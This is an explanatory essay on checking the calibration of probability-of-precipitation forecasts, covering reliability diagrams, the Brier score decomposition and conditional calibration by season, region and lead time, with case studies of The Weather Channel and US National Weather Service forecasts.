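# Checking weather forecasts by place, season and lead time, and what it suggests for claims that language models are calibrated

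## What calibration means and why it depends on the cases counted

Forecast verification compares past forecasts with what then happened. *Survey of Common Verification Methods in Meteorology* (Stanski, Wilson and Burrows, 1989), a manual written for Canada's weather service, gives two reasons for doing it. The first is administrative, as the service originally used verification to make the case to Parliament for providing forecasts at all. The second is scientific, to find out where forecasts go wrong in enough detail to improve them. The statisticians Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery point out that meteorologists developed much of the method.

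A single forecast of a "70% chance of rain" is hard to check. A dry day does not show that the forecast was wrong, because three in ten days with a 70% chance of rain should be dry, so the check needs many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the occasions with a 70% forecast, on 20% of the occasions with a 20% forecast, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses. Meteorologists also call this property reliability.

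The definition does not use a "true" probability of rain on a given day, which the statistician Dawid (1982) counts as an advantage in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. An earlier writer had tried to define the true probability as the frequency of rain over days that are identical in all relevant respects. Dawid doubted that anyone could pick out such days in practice, or that two forecasters would pick the same ones. Calibration requires only a collection of forecasts and their outcomes, but someone has to choose that collection.

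### The reliability diagram

The usual tool for checking calibration is the reliability diagram. To build one, the analyst sorts the forecasts into bins by their stated probability. The *Probability Verification* page from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, has ten bins with midpoints at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. For each bin, the analyst works out how often the event occurred and plots that frequency against the forecast probability. Perfectly calibrated forecasts give points on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the probabilities were too high, which meteorologists call overforecasting, and a point above it means they were too low.

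The curve usually comes with a small histogram of the number of forecasts in each bin. The histogram shows how much data lies behind each point and how sharp the forecasts are, meaning how often their probabilities are near 0 or 100% rather than in between.

A Canadian comparison in the manual's second chapter, *Common Verification Methods*, shows why a reader needs both parts. Two statistical methods forecast the chance of more than 10 mm of precipitation in a 12-hour period at 72 stations over one year, or roughly 50,000 cases. Such heavy falls occurred less than 5% of the time. The first method's forecasts covered the whole scale, including 49 of nearly 100%, but every probability above 20% was too high. When it forecast anything above 60%, heavy precipitation followed about 30% of the time, however high the forecast. The second method's probabilities stayed close to the observed frequencies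 and never went above 50%, which is still a strong warning for an event this rare. Stanski and his co-authors do not say which method is better, since that depends on the use.

The points on a diagram also move about by chance. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, from July to September 2016. That is 92 days, so ten bins hold about nine forecasts each on average. Plotting one forecasting method with nine, ten and eleven bins gave three drastically different curves. The paper instead uses an algorithm to choose the bins, merging neighbouring forecast values wherever the observed frequency would otherwise fall as the forecast rises. It then simulates outcomes as if the forecasts were calibrated, and draws a band around the diagonal to show how far the curve strays by chance. Only a curve that leaves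 the band is evidence of miscalibration. This test still assumes that the cases are independent, which successive days of weather may not be.

### Two factors and a score

The theory behind the diagram is due to Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, which Glahn (2004) calls a landmark. They start from the joint distribution of forecasts and observations: how often each forecast value f occurs together with each outcome x. For rain, x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. If forecasters may use 13 probability values, there are 26 combinations, and since their frequencies must add up to 1, it takes 25 numbers to describe the record completely. Murphy and Winkler split this distribution into two factors:

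p(f, x) = p(f) p(x | f)

The factor p(x | f) is the frequency of each outcome given the forecast, which they call calibration. The factor p(f) is how often each forecast value was issued, which they call refinement. Hence the name calibration-refinement factorization. As Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, explains, a reliability diagram is a picture of exactly these two things, with the curve for the first and the inset histogram for the second. (One can also factor the other way, as p(x) p(f | x), which sorts the cases by outcome and answers a different question.)

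The Brier score condenses the whole record to one number. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. In 1973 Murphy showed that the score breaks into three parts. Suppose there are n forecasts in all and nₖ of them have the value fₖ. Write oₖ for the frequency of rain after those forecasts, and o for the frequency of rain overall. Then

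Brier score = o(1 − o) + (1/n) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/n) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)²

The first term is the variance of the observations, which measures how hard the forecasting problem is and which the forecaster cannot change. The second is calibration error, the average squared distance of the curve from the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts at each point. The third is resolution, which measures how much the observed frequencies at different forecast values differ from the overall frequency. Resolution is subtracted because it improves the score.

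Calibration is thus one component of forecast quality, and often a small one. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, compares two sets of experimental forecasts of aircraft icing near large US cities. The first set, outlooks for 12 to 18 hours ahead, had a curve close to the diagonal. The second set, for 1 to 8 hours ahead, gave probabilities that were too high. When the forecasters gave 50%, icing occurred only about 25% of the time. Yet the second set had the better Brier score, 0.17 against 0.21. Part of that gap arose because icing was less common in the second set, which made it a little easier to score well. But the second set also had the better Brier skill score, 24% against 17%, which allows for this difference by measuring the improvement over a constant forecast of the observed frequency. Its forecasts were more spread out and separated icing from no icing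 better, which more than made up for the bias.

The opposite case is a forecaster who is perfectly calibrated but has no skill. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts 30% every day is calibrated, and their diagram has a single point on the diagonal. The calibration error and the resolution are both zero, so the Brier score equals the variance of the observations, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. For an event with a base rate of 5%, such as thunderstorms at some stations, forecasting the base rate every day scores a little under 0.05. This score is much better but reflects no more skill, which is why the Canadian manual warns against comparing Brier scores from different samples.

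Zhu and Ebert add that calibration, unlike resolution, can in principle be repaired afterwards. If an event happens on only 25% of the days when a forecaster gives it a 50% chance, a user who has seen the diagram can relabel those forecasts as 25%. Relabelling cannot create resolution, because it cannot separate days to which the forecaster gave the same probability.

Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, call a forecast ideal relative to a body of information if it equals the probability of the event given that information. By their definition, a constant forecast of the base rate is ideal relative to no information, but it can be wrong for a user who knows the season. If it rains on 40% of winter days and 20% of summer days, with equally many of each, a constant 30% forecast is calibrated over the year but ten points too low in winter and ten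 points too high in summer.

### Calibration within each stratum

A stratum is a subset of forecasts that share a stated property, such as a season, a region or a lead time (the interval between issuing a forecast and the time it is about). Murphy and Winkler's original framework includes only the forecast and the outcome, not such a property. Baldwin (2023) notes in *Application of Multi-Dimensional Stratification in Forecast Verification* that Murphy extended the framework in 1995 to divide the results by an outside variable.

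With that variable one can define a stronger property than calibration over the pool. Forecasts have conditional calibration with respect to a list of strata if

P(rain | f, s) = f for every forecast value f and every stratum s.

This means that it rains on 70% of the winter days with a 70% forecast, on 70% of the summer days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for the rest of the list. The term has another meaning in some papers. Gneiting and Resin use it for calibration conditional on features of the forecast itself, and deliberately leave outside variables such as season out of their theory. They follow Dawid's principle that one should judge a forecaster only on the forecasts and outcomes. That rule is reasonable for grading forecasters whose methods one does not know, but it is less helpful to someone who has to act on a forecast and knows what season it is.

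The pool and the strata are tied together by an identity, which is just the law of total probability:

P(rain | f) = Σₛ P(s | f) P(rain | f, s)

The overall frequency of rain after a given forecast f is a weighted average of the frequencies in the strata, such as seasons. The weight of stratum s is P(s | f), its share of the forecasts with that value. If a forecaster issues 70% mostly in winter, the pooled frequency for 70% mostly reflects winter, even though the seasons are equally long.

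An invented example shows what the averaging can hide. A forecaster has said 70% on 1,000 occasions, half in winter and half in summer. In winter it rained on 80% of them, in summer on 60%. The pooled frequency is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%, which is perfect, and the forecasts were wrong by ten points in each season. Next, keep the forecaster and both seasonal frequencies the same and let winter supply four fifths of the forecasts:

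| Where the 70% forecasts fall | Rain in winter | Rain in summer | Rain in the pool | Pooled frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half in winter | 400 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
| Four fifths in winter | 640 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 760 of 1,000 | 76% |

The pooled figure is now six points above the forecast, although the forecasting has not changed and neither has the weather that followed a 70% forecast in each season. Depending on winter's share, the pooled frequency can lie anywhere from 60% to 80%. It equals 70% only when that share is one half, so the perfect result in the first row depended on the mix of seasons as much as on the forecaster.

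The Brier score measures the loss. With equal numbers of forecasts in the two seasons, the 70% forecasts score 0.21, while forecasts of 80% in winter and 60% in summer would have scored 0.20. The calibration error in the pooled decomposition is zero despite this difference of 0.01. Scoring the seasons separately gives a calibration error of 0.01 in each. The correction that Zhu and Ebert describe therefore has to be made season by season. A user who works from the pooled diagram will find the point for 70% on the diagonal and leave the forecasts unchanged, although they are wrong in both seasons.

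Suppose a builder can cover fresh concrete for 650 dollars and loses 1,000 dollars if rain falls on it uncovered. (Brown describes this kind of choice as the cost-loss model.) Covering is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 65%, so the builder covers when the forecast is 70%. In winter this is the right choice, because the real chance is 80% and leaving the concrete open would cost 800 dollars on average. In summer the real chance is 60%, so leaving it open would cost only 600 dollars on average, and covering it wastes 50. A second builder, who pays 750 dollars to cover, makes the wrong choice in winter, leaving the concrete open because the forecast is 70% when the real chance is 80%. Both builders were correctly told that the forecasts were calibrated, but that is because the winter and summer errors cancel out, which doesn't help a builder who works only in summer.

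A claim that a system is calibrated describes an average over some set of cases, called the reference population. The claim can be true of that set as a whole but false of the particular cases someone is dealing with. It can also become false when the mix of cases changes, even if nothing has gone wrong with the system.

### What survives a change in the mix

A forecaster who is conditionally calibrated, with P(rain | f, s) = f in every stratum, is also calibrated over any mixture of strata, because each term in the average equals f and so the average is f whatever the weights. For example, a forecaster who is calibrated in both winter and summer is calibrated over a year with four fifths of the forecasts in winter, and also for a user who only looks at summer forecasts. Calibration over one mixture does not imply calibration in each stratum, as the earlier example showed.

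The guarantee holds only if the mix of cases within each stratum stays the same. Suppose that rain follows 70% of the winter forecasts of 70%, but that half of these forecasts concern broad weather fronts, which bring rain 75% of the time, and half concern scattered showers, which bring rain 65% of the time. If fronts make up four fifths of the cases in a later winter, the overall frequency rises to 73%, and the forecaster is no longer quite calibrated in winter. This happens because each stratum is itself a pool of finer strata. Conditional calibration therefore protects against changes in the proportions of the listed strata, but not against changes inside them. It also gives no assurance about a stratum that nobody listed, such as spring in this example.

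Any real claim of conditional calibration can cover only a finite list of groupings, and it ought to state that list. Forecasts can be checked separately for fronts and showers, then by wind direction, then by hour. Continuing this division to the end would require groups of days identical in all relevant respects, which Dawid thought nobody could identify.

### When to pool and when to sort

Meteorologists have a settled view on whether to pool forecasts or divide them into subsets. In its online guide to verification, the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international body, explains that pooling gives more trustworthy statistics because the sample is larger. But pooling can hide differences in performance when the data are not homogeneous, and can skew the results toward whatever is sampled most, such as regions with many weather stations or days without severe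 weather. Some common measures can also overstate skill when computed over a mixed sample, as Hamill and Juras (2006) showed in detail. The group recommends dividing the sample into nearly homogeneous subsets, for instance by season or region, and keeping each subset large enough for trustworthy statistics.

Stanski and colleagues reached much the same position in 1989. They call sorting by season or time of day external stratification, because the sorting rule does not depend on the element being verified. Their example is yes-or-no precipitation forecasts in Canada, which are usually more accurate in winter because summer rain often falls from small convective storms that are hard to locate in advance. They thought weather services had oversold summary scores, because a forecaster can't learn how well a model handles one type of low-pressure system from a score for all weather combined.

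The main obstacle is the group's proviso about sample size. If a calibrated forecaster makes 1,000 independent forecasts of 70%, the observed frequency will typically miss 70% by about 1.4 percentage points (one standard error) by chance alone. If those forecasts are divided evenly among four seasons, three regions and three lead times, each of the 36 strata has about 28, and the typical miss rises to nearly 9 points. An error as large as the ten points in the invented example would then be hard to tell from chance. The Canadian manual suggests that reliability curves usually settle down with more than 50 cases in each probability category. Fifty cases are enough to show gross errors, but the typical miss at 70% is still 6.5 points.

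*Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (2026) covers solar and wind forecasts given as ranges, which are calibrated when the stated share of outcomes falls inside the range. A single setting for all cases can be right on average but make the ranges too narrow in some conditions and too wide in others, so for solar forecasts the method sets the width separately for each hour of the day. Hours with fewer than 30 past cases use the single setting instead. This avoids erratic widths, but it means the hours with the least data have no calibration of their own.

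*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) sorts a weather forecaster's predictions by the forecaster's own stated uncertainty into three groups of about 122 (low, medium and high) and repeats the calibration test in each. All three groups pass. The paper describes the result as reassuring but adds that a test on so few cases has limited power. With 122 independent cases, the share of outcomes inside a range meant to hold half of them will typically be off by 4.5 percentage points by chance. A pass therefore makes large errors unlikely in any group, but errors of a few points are still quite possible.

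## The Weather Channel's rain forecasts, sorted by lead time and season

The Weather Channel is a US television network whose website gave a ten-day forecast for any US city, with a probability of precipitation for each day. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected these probabilities from 2 November 2004 to 16 January 2006. They analysed 169,163 forecasts for 42 locations, enough to sort by season and by lead time, which ranged from 0 days (the same day) to 9. They wanted to know whether the public could take the forecasts at face value, and found that it depended on the probability, the season and the lead time.

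### Matching forecasts to rain gauges

The Weather Channel did not archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim saved them once a day with a spreadsheet macro. They started with one major city in each of the 50 states. Each probability covered 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. local time, but the company's website kept only daily rainfall records, so Bickel and Kim took hourly observations from the National Climatic Data Center for the weather station nearest each forecast location. They counted anything under 0.01 inches as dry.

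Bickel and Kim dropped the locations in Alaska, California, Colorado, Idaho, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and Vermont because the nearest station was more than 20 km away. The worst case was Valdez, Alaska, where the station was 72 km away and differed in elevation by 1,571 metres. Rain at such a station is a poor guide to rain in the town, and an analyst who used it would count the mismatch as the forecaster's error. At the remaining 42 locations, the station was about 7 km away on average and never more than 16 km. The results average these 42 cities with equal weight, so Cheyenne counts as much as New York.

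A shower can hit the city and miss a gauge only 7 km away. Such mismatches pull the observed frequencies toward the base rate of about 20%, which can make good forecasts look less sharp than they were. The mismatches can't push the frequency after a given forecast further from the base rate.

Two definitions also matter. The company's 12-hour probability was the highest of its hourly probabilities. By itself, this should make the forecasts too low, because the chance of rain at some point in 12 hours is at least as high as the chance in the most likely hour. For same-day forecasts, Bickel and Kim left out any rain that fell before the forecast time, which shortened the window in some time zones. It rained in 21.2% of the one-day-ahead cases and 18.0% of the same-day cases, while the average forecast fell only from 24.5% to 23.2%. Some of the same-day bias may therefore come from the shorter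 window, if the company's figure still referred to the whole day.

### A band for chance

To allow for chance, Bickel and Kim drew a band around the diagonal of the reliability diagram. If the true chance of rain is f on each of N independent occasions, the observed frequency will fall 99% of the time within

f ± 2.576 √(f(1 − f)/N)

The square root is the standard error of the frequency. The factor 2.576 makes the band cover the middle 99% of a normal distribution. Bickel and Kim called a forecast value miscalibrated when the observed frequency was outside the band.

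The Weather Channel gave a same-day forecast of 20% on 4,930 occasions. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 4,930), or 0.57 percentage points, so the band runs from about 18.5% to 21.5%. It rained on 5.5% of those occasions, or about 270 times, compared with the 986 expected from a calibrated forecaster.

The formula assumes that the forecasts are independent, but one rain system can cover several of the cities for days. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), a later study with more data, acknowledges that the assumption is false and that a correct band would be wider. The band would have to be about ten times as wide to include 5.5%. The 4,930 forecasts would then carry no more information than 50 independent ones, or one every nine days across all 42 cities, from Honolulu to Maine. Dependence that strong is not credible, so the error at 20%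 is real. It would be much harder to tell whether a miss of two or three points was real.

Bickel and Kim left out any forecast value used fewer than 40 times at a given lead time, which removed only 154 of the 169,163 forecasts from the pooled analysis. They based the cutoff on a rule of thumb that the normal approximation works well when N f(1 − f) is above 10, where N is the number of forecasts and f is the forecast probability. This requires 40 forecasts at f = 50% but more than 110 at 10% or 90%, so the cutoff is too lenient near the ends of the scale. In the pooled record, however, every value from 10% to 90% that passed the cutoff also met the rule of thumb, though the 113 forecasts of 90% made two days ahead only narrowly did. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, avoid the approximation by resampling the forecasts to find how far a reliable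 forecaster's observed frequencies would stray from the forecast probabilities.

For same-day forecasts, the values from 40% to 90% passed the test, while 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 100% failed. The failures at 0% and 100% mean little, because f(1 − f) is zero there and the band has no width, so a single wet day after a 0% forecast is enough to fail. Bickel and Kim suggest that the company should not issue these two values.

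The passes are weaker evidence than the failure at 20%. The company forecast 70% for the same day only 234 times, so any observed frequency from 62% to 78% would have passed. Bickel and Kim conclude that people can take same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% at face value, but these made up only 19% of same-day forecasts (3,325 of 17,338). The 20% forecast was the most common and accounts for about four fifths of the average same-day bias.

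### Warm and cool seasons

That average bias, the mean forecast minus the observed frequency, was +0.052, or 5.2 percentage points too much rain. Bickel and Kim divided the record into a cool season (October to March) and a warm season (April to September), with these results for the same-day forecasts:

| Season | Forecasts | Mean forecast | Frequency of rain | Bias (points) | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
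| Cool | 10,374 | 21.0% | 18.1% | +2.9 | 44.3% |
| Warm | 6,938 | 26.2% | 17.6% | +8.6 | 22.5% |
| Both | 17,338 | 23.2% | 18.0% | +5.2 | 35.9% |

The bias was three times as large in the warm season. It rained slightly less often then, but the company forecast more rain. The pooled figure is the average of the two seasons, weighted by their numbers of forecasts:

(10,374 × 2.9 + 6,938 × 8.6) / 17,312 = 5.2

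(The two seasons add up to 26 fewer than the pool because the company forecast 90% only 26 times in the warm season, which is below the cutoff.)

The cool season has 60% of the weight because the record runs from one November to the second January after it, which covers one warm season and well over one cool season. With equal weights, the bias would have been 5.75 points. The figure of 5.2 therefore depends partly on when the record starts and ends. It also describes neither season well. In the warm season, the forecasts overstated the chance of rain by nearly nine points on average.

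Some forecast values that passed over the whole record also failed in one of the seasons. Forecasts of 40% failed in the warm season, when the company overforecast at every value below 50%, and forecasts of 80% failed in the cool season. The advice to take forecasts of 40% to 90% at face value therefore holds for the seasons combined, but not for each season.

At a lead time of seven days, the pooled bias was −1.5 points, the smallest in magnitude at any lead time. It combined biases of −2.7 points in the cool season and +0.4 points in the warm season, which partly cancelled.

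National Weather Service forecasts were also less skillful in the warm season. In an earlier study, Murphy and Winkler found same-day skill scores of 57% in the cool season and 37% in the warm season. It is harder to predict where summer showers will fall, which can explain why summer forecasts are less decisive, but not why they are biased too high.

### Why skill should fall with lead time and calibration need not

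The skill score, which measures improvement over always forecasting the base rate, fell from 35.9% for same-day forecasts to 0.4% at seven days ahead and −12.0% at eight.

Skill should fall as lead time grows, because weather is harder to predict further ahead, but forecasts can stay calibrated. A forecaster who knows less about next week than about this afternoon can move next week's probabilities toward the base rate. The forecasts for this afternoon might range from 0 to 90% and those for next week only from 15% to 30%, and at either lead time it could still rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Bickel and Kim write that a forecast of f should come true with frequency f whether it is for the next hour or the next year.

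Bickel and colleagues show that the skill score of calibrated forecasts equals the variance of the forecasts divided by the variance of the outcomes, so it cannot be negative. The eight-day forecasts varied enough that their skill score would have been 29% if they had been calibrated. Their actual score was −12.0%, which means that a constant forecast of the base rate would have done better.

Bickel and Kim also report the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which helps to separate the two kinds of loss. The square of this correlation is the skill score the forecasts would have had after the best straight-line relabelling, chosen with hindsight. At eight days, this relabelling would change a forecast of 0% to about 13% and a forecast of 60% to about 32%. The fourth column below gives the resulting skill score for each lead time.

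| Lead time (days) | Bias (points) | Skill score | Skill after relabelling | Forecasts of 50% | Forecasts of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.2 | 35.9% | 37.8% | 909 | 602 |
| 1 | +3.4 | 32.4% | 33.1% | 833 | 877 |
| 2 | +3.1 | 24.2% | 24.9% | 457 | 936 |
| 3 | +3.1 | 16.1% | 17.3% | 231 | 720 |
| 4 | +2.5 | 11.8% | 12.4% | 244 | 545 |
| 5 | +2.1 | 8.1% | 8.4% | 232 | 435 |
| 6 | +1.9 | 5.4% | 5.9% | 228 | 468 |
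| 7 | −1.5 | 0.4% | 3.1% | 63 | 564 |
| 8 | +5.2 | −12.0% | 3.1% | 95 | 4,082 |
| 9 | +2.1 | −8.2% | 2.5% | 105 | 2,306 |

Up to day 6 the two skill columns stay close and fall together. Most of that decline is a loss of predictive information, which relabelling the forecasts could not restore. Between day 7 and day 8 the information hardly changes, but the actual score drops by 12 points because of a loss of calibration, which a user with the right diagram could have corrected.

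A straight-line correction cannot repair an error confined to a few values, like the one at 20%, so the small same-day gap understates the miscalibration. Bickel and Kim also saw the middle of the scale drift away from the diagonal well before day 7, but this had little effect on the scores because by day 6 only about 4% of the forecasts were 50% or higher.

The average bias does not reflect these differences in skill. It was 5.2 points for both the same-day and eight-day forecasts, though the same-day forecasts were the most skilful in the record and the eight-day forecasts were worse than always forecasting the same probability.

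### Tracing the errors to their causes

Bickel and Kim learned how the company made its forecasts from Bruce Rose, a meteorologist and software designer there. Computer systems supplied guidance from weather models, statistics and climate records. Human forecasters then edited it, but rarely beyond day 6, so the forecasts for days 7 to 9 were almost entirely machine output.

This matches the break in the table. The company's procedure changed between day 6 and day 8, though nothing in the atmosphere changes abruptly over that span. The number of 60% forecasts rose from 468 at day 6 to 4,082 at day 8, a quarter of that day's total, while 50% forecasts almost disappeared. Forecasts of 0% and 60% together made up nearly 40% of those for days 8 and 9. Bickel and Kim thought that nobody could justify such extreme values so far ahead. At day 9, it rained only 12% to 32% of the time, whichever value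 was forecast, so calibrated forecasts would have had to stay within that range.

The gap at 50% was deliberate. Bickel and colleagues, who found it again in forecasts from 2008 to 2010, report that the company thought users would take 50% as an admission of ignorance. But 50% is more than twice the base rate, so it is a strong statement about rain. A milder gap appears at days 2 to 6, where 60% was forecast at least about twice as often as 50%. Bickel and Kim interpreted this as a "ghost" of the machine guidance that the human forecasters had edited.

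They also infer that the human forecasters added considerable skill, because the edited forecasts were much better than the unedited ones. This is only weak evidence, since all the edited forecasts were for shorter lead times, when forecasting is easier, and there are no unedited forecasts for the same days to compare them with.

The forecasts overstate low chances of rain for a different reason. Forecasters could not change a probability directly. They changed the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and an algorithm then adjusted a set of weather variables as little as possible to fit the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry. Bickel and Kim suggest that the algorithm treated all these dry values as nearly equivalent, so a forecast could be 20% when it should have been close to zero. This would also explain why the company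 forecast a 10% chance of rain for the same day only half as often as 20%.

The differences by lead time support the idea that editing introduced the error. Same-day forecasts of 20% were far too high. In the unedited forecasts nine days ahead, the low values were too low, with rain on at least 12% of the days given a 0% chance. If the machine guidance had caused the excess, the low nine-day forecasts should have been too high as well.

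Nate Silver, a writer on forecasting, gives a different explanation in a magazine article that Curry (2012) excerpts in *The weatherman is not a moron*. Silver writes that for years, when the Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. He says the channel was catering to viewers, who mind unexpected rain more than an unexpected dry day. The article quotes Rose, by then a former vice president of the company, as saying that with zero bias "we'd probably be in trouble."

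The seasonal results don't show which of the two accounts is right. A company worried about picnics would exaggerate the chance of rain most in the warm season, but forecasters probably also make more edits for isolated thunder then. Both accounts may be true, since a company can tolerate a bias that its software created. Silver's figure leaves out the lead time. It fits the same-day forecasts, but it can't be right for forecasts of 20% made nine days ahead, because it rained after at least 12% of those.

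The company replaced the editing system in the summer of 2014, after about 12 years of use, according to *A Human Over the Loop Forecast Paradigm at The Weather Company (TWC)* (Rose, Eck and colleagues, 2015). Under the new system, forecasters set limits on the machine forecast instead of rewriting it. In a staff survey, one forecaster found it hard to believe how little the old edits had improved the forecasts. Rain forecasts got better after the change, but this doesn't clearly test Bickel and Kim's explanation, because the company had overhauled the machine guidance at the same time. Rose and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to that overhaul.

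## US National Weather Service rain forecasts across nine climate regions

The National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency, issues its own rain probabilities. In *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, Murphy and Winkler (1992) sorted a sample of these forecasts by season, lead time and whether a model or a person made them. Overall the forecasts were fairly well calibrated, unbiased and skilful, with some differences among the groups. Over three successive lead times, skill fell from 57% to 30% in the cool season and from 37% to 21% in the warm season.

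Bickel and colleagues later sorted a much larger record by place as well. They collected 12.8 million forecasts from 1 November 2008 to 31 October 2010 for 734 stations across the contiguous United States, and divided them into NOAA's nine climate regions and two seasons. The forecasts came from the Weather Service, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather, a company in San Francisco. Only 1.4 million came from the Weather Service, because the researchers used its forecasts for just one to three days ahead.

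### The Weather Service's bias and skill

Averaged over all regions, the Weather Service gave too low a chance of rain in both seasons and at every lead time:

| Season | Days ahead | Mean forecast | Frequency of rain | Bias (points) | Weather Service skill | Weather Channel skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 1 | 20.1% | 21.8% | −1.7 | 46.9% | 42.0% |
| Cool | 2 | 18.8% | 21.9% | −3.1 | 40.9% | 36.9% |
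| Cool | 3 | 16.8% | 21.8% | −5.0 | 32.9% | 26.9% |
| Warm | 1 | 18.9% | 22.0% | −3.0 | 35.8% | 33.0% |
| Warm | 2 | 17.5% | 21.9% | −4.5 | 29.5% | 27.8% |
| Warm | 3 | 15.8% | 21.9% | −6.0 | 22.3% | 19.9% |

Calibration need not worsen with lead time, but the Weather Service's average forecast fell by about three percentage points between one and three days ahead, while the frequency of rain stayed at 22%. Among warm-season forecasts for the next day, only those of 10% and 90% passed the calibration test, though those of 20% and 30% came close. Bickel and colleagues suggest that adding five points to every forecast from 40% to 80% would have helped.

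The skill of next-day forecasts in the cool season ranged from 28.2% in the West North Central region, on the northern Plains, to 51.6% in the Southeast. In the warm season, skill fell to 29.9% in the Southeast, the second-lowest of the nine regions, and rose to 32.0% in the West North Central region. The West North Central was the only region where next-day forecasts were more skilful in the warm season, so the national finding that rain is easier to forecast in the cool season does not hold there.

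Part of this variation comes from the climate. A forecaster has little room to improve on the base rate where the weather varies little, and skill tended to be lower where the observations had low variance. But the West (California and Nevada) had by far the lowest variance in the warm season and still had the third-highest next-day skill.

### What the same forecast meant in different regions

A skill score doesn't tell a user what a 60% forecast means where they live. That takes the frequency of rain after each forecast value, region by region. Bickel and colleagues printed these frequencies for the Weather Service only as warm-season averages over all regions, and offered the rest on request. For The Weather Channel, there is a set of regional tables made from the same data, called *What's the chance of rain?*. These are the figures for seven regions in the cool season, for forecasts made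 one day ahead:

| Region | Rain after a 20% forecast | After 30% | After 60% | After 90% | After 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | 6% | 20% | 48% | 75% | 79% |
| East North Central | 7% | 15% | 49% | 75% | 77% |
| Northeast | 11% | 19% | 51% | 86% | 90% |
| Central | 10% | 21% | 60% | 94% | 93% |
| South | 10% | 28% | 65% | 89% | 90% |
| West | 13% | 31% | 65% | 92% | 97% |
| Southeast | 13% | 32% | 71% | 94% | 97% |

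The East North Central region consists of Iowa, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin. A winter forecast of 30% there should have been 15%, while the same forecast in the Southeast needed no correction. When The Weather Channel forecast a 100% chance of precipitation, none fell almost one time in four in the East North Central region, but only about one time in thirty in the Southeast and the West.

Most of the difference disappeared in the warm season. When the next-day forecast was 30%, it rained between 26% and 31% of the time in all seven regions. When the forecast was 100%, it rained 92% of the time in the East North Central region and 91% of the time in the Southeast. Checking the forecasts therefore requires sorting them by both region and season. Sorting only by region would have averaged the East North Central region's 15% in winter with its 28% in summer, and sorting only by season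 would have averaged its winter 15% with the Southeast's 32%.

Snow may be part of the explanation. The two regions with the lowest winter figures include snowy states such as Minnesota and Colorado, and rain gauges catch snow poorly when it is windy. If a gauge missed light snow, the record would show a false alarm even though the forecast was right. Correcting the forecasts for this observation error would make them worse.

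The tables leave out any combination with fewer than 30 forecasts, but they don't give the counts for the rest. The printed totals don't help, because the Southwest table in *What's the chance of rain?* has the same totals as the East North Central table in both seasons. The frequencies differ, so this looks like a copied caption. The 77% could therefore come from only a few dozen forecasts, and with 30 independent forecasts its standard error would be about 8 points. Precipitation was less frequent in the East North Central region than in the Southeast at every next-day winter forecast probability from 10% to 100%, which is better evidence than the 77% alone.

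In the national results for the warm season, rain followed 84% of The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts of a 70% chance of rain, a higher rate than for its forecasts of 80%. The regional tables show this reversal in the Southeast, the Central region and the Southwest, but not in the other four regions.

At long lead times, a forecast can look good just because rain is rare. When The Weather Channel gave a 0% chance of rain nine days ahead in the warm season, it rained 20% of the time in the East North Central region but only 2% of the time in the West, according to *What's the chance of rain?*. The nine-day forecasts had negative skill in both regions. Judging from the variance of the observations, it rained in only about 5% of the forecast periods in the West, so a dry forecast there would nearly always have been right.

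### A ranking that survived the sorting

The Weather Service had more skill than The Weather Channel at all three lead times in both seasons. When the data are also split by region, it had more skill in 50 of the 54 comparisons, even though calibration was so uneven. Bickel and colleagues divided their data to guard against Simpson's paradox, in which a provider does better in the pooled data but worse in every subset.

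Its largest margin was 12 points, for three-day forecasts in the Northwest in the cool season, and its smallest was less than half a point. Three of the four exceptions were in the West in the cool season, where The Weather Channel led by 50.8% to 47.6% at one day, 43.8% to 42.6% at two and 35.1% to 31.8% at three. The fourth was the East North Central region in the warm season at three days, by 19.0% to 18.5%. (The paper's text counts only three exceptions. It omits the three-day one in the West, which is in its table.)

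The pooled result was a good guide to choosing between the two providers nearly everywhere, except in California and Nevada in winter. But it did not show whether rain followed 30% of the time when a provider forecast a 30% chance. In the Weather Service's skill scores, resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, counted for about ten times as much as calibration error, so the ranking mostly reflects resolution. A provider can have better resolution than its rival in every region even if rain follows its 30% forecasts more often in some regions than in others.

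The Weather Channel had the smaller average bias in five of the six combinations of season and lead time. Yet two days ahead in the warm season, the Weather Service had more skill even though its average forecast was 4.5 percentage points below the frequency of rain and The Weather Channel's was within 0.2 points of it.

The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts in the warm season were only 0.6 percentage points too high on average because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Across the seven regions, it rained after 7% to 12% of its 20% forecasts and after 73% to 87% of its 70% forecasts.

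CustomWeather's forecasts three days ahead had higher skill than the Weather Service's in both seasons (34.5% against 32.9%, and 25.5% against 22.3%). However, the two are harder to compare because they were forecasting different events: CustomWeather's probabilities covered 24 hours and the Weather Service's covered 12.

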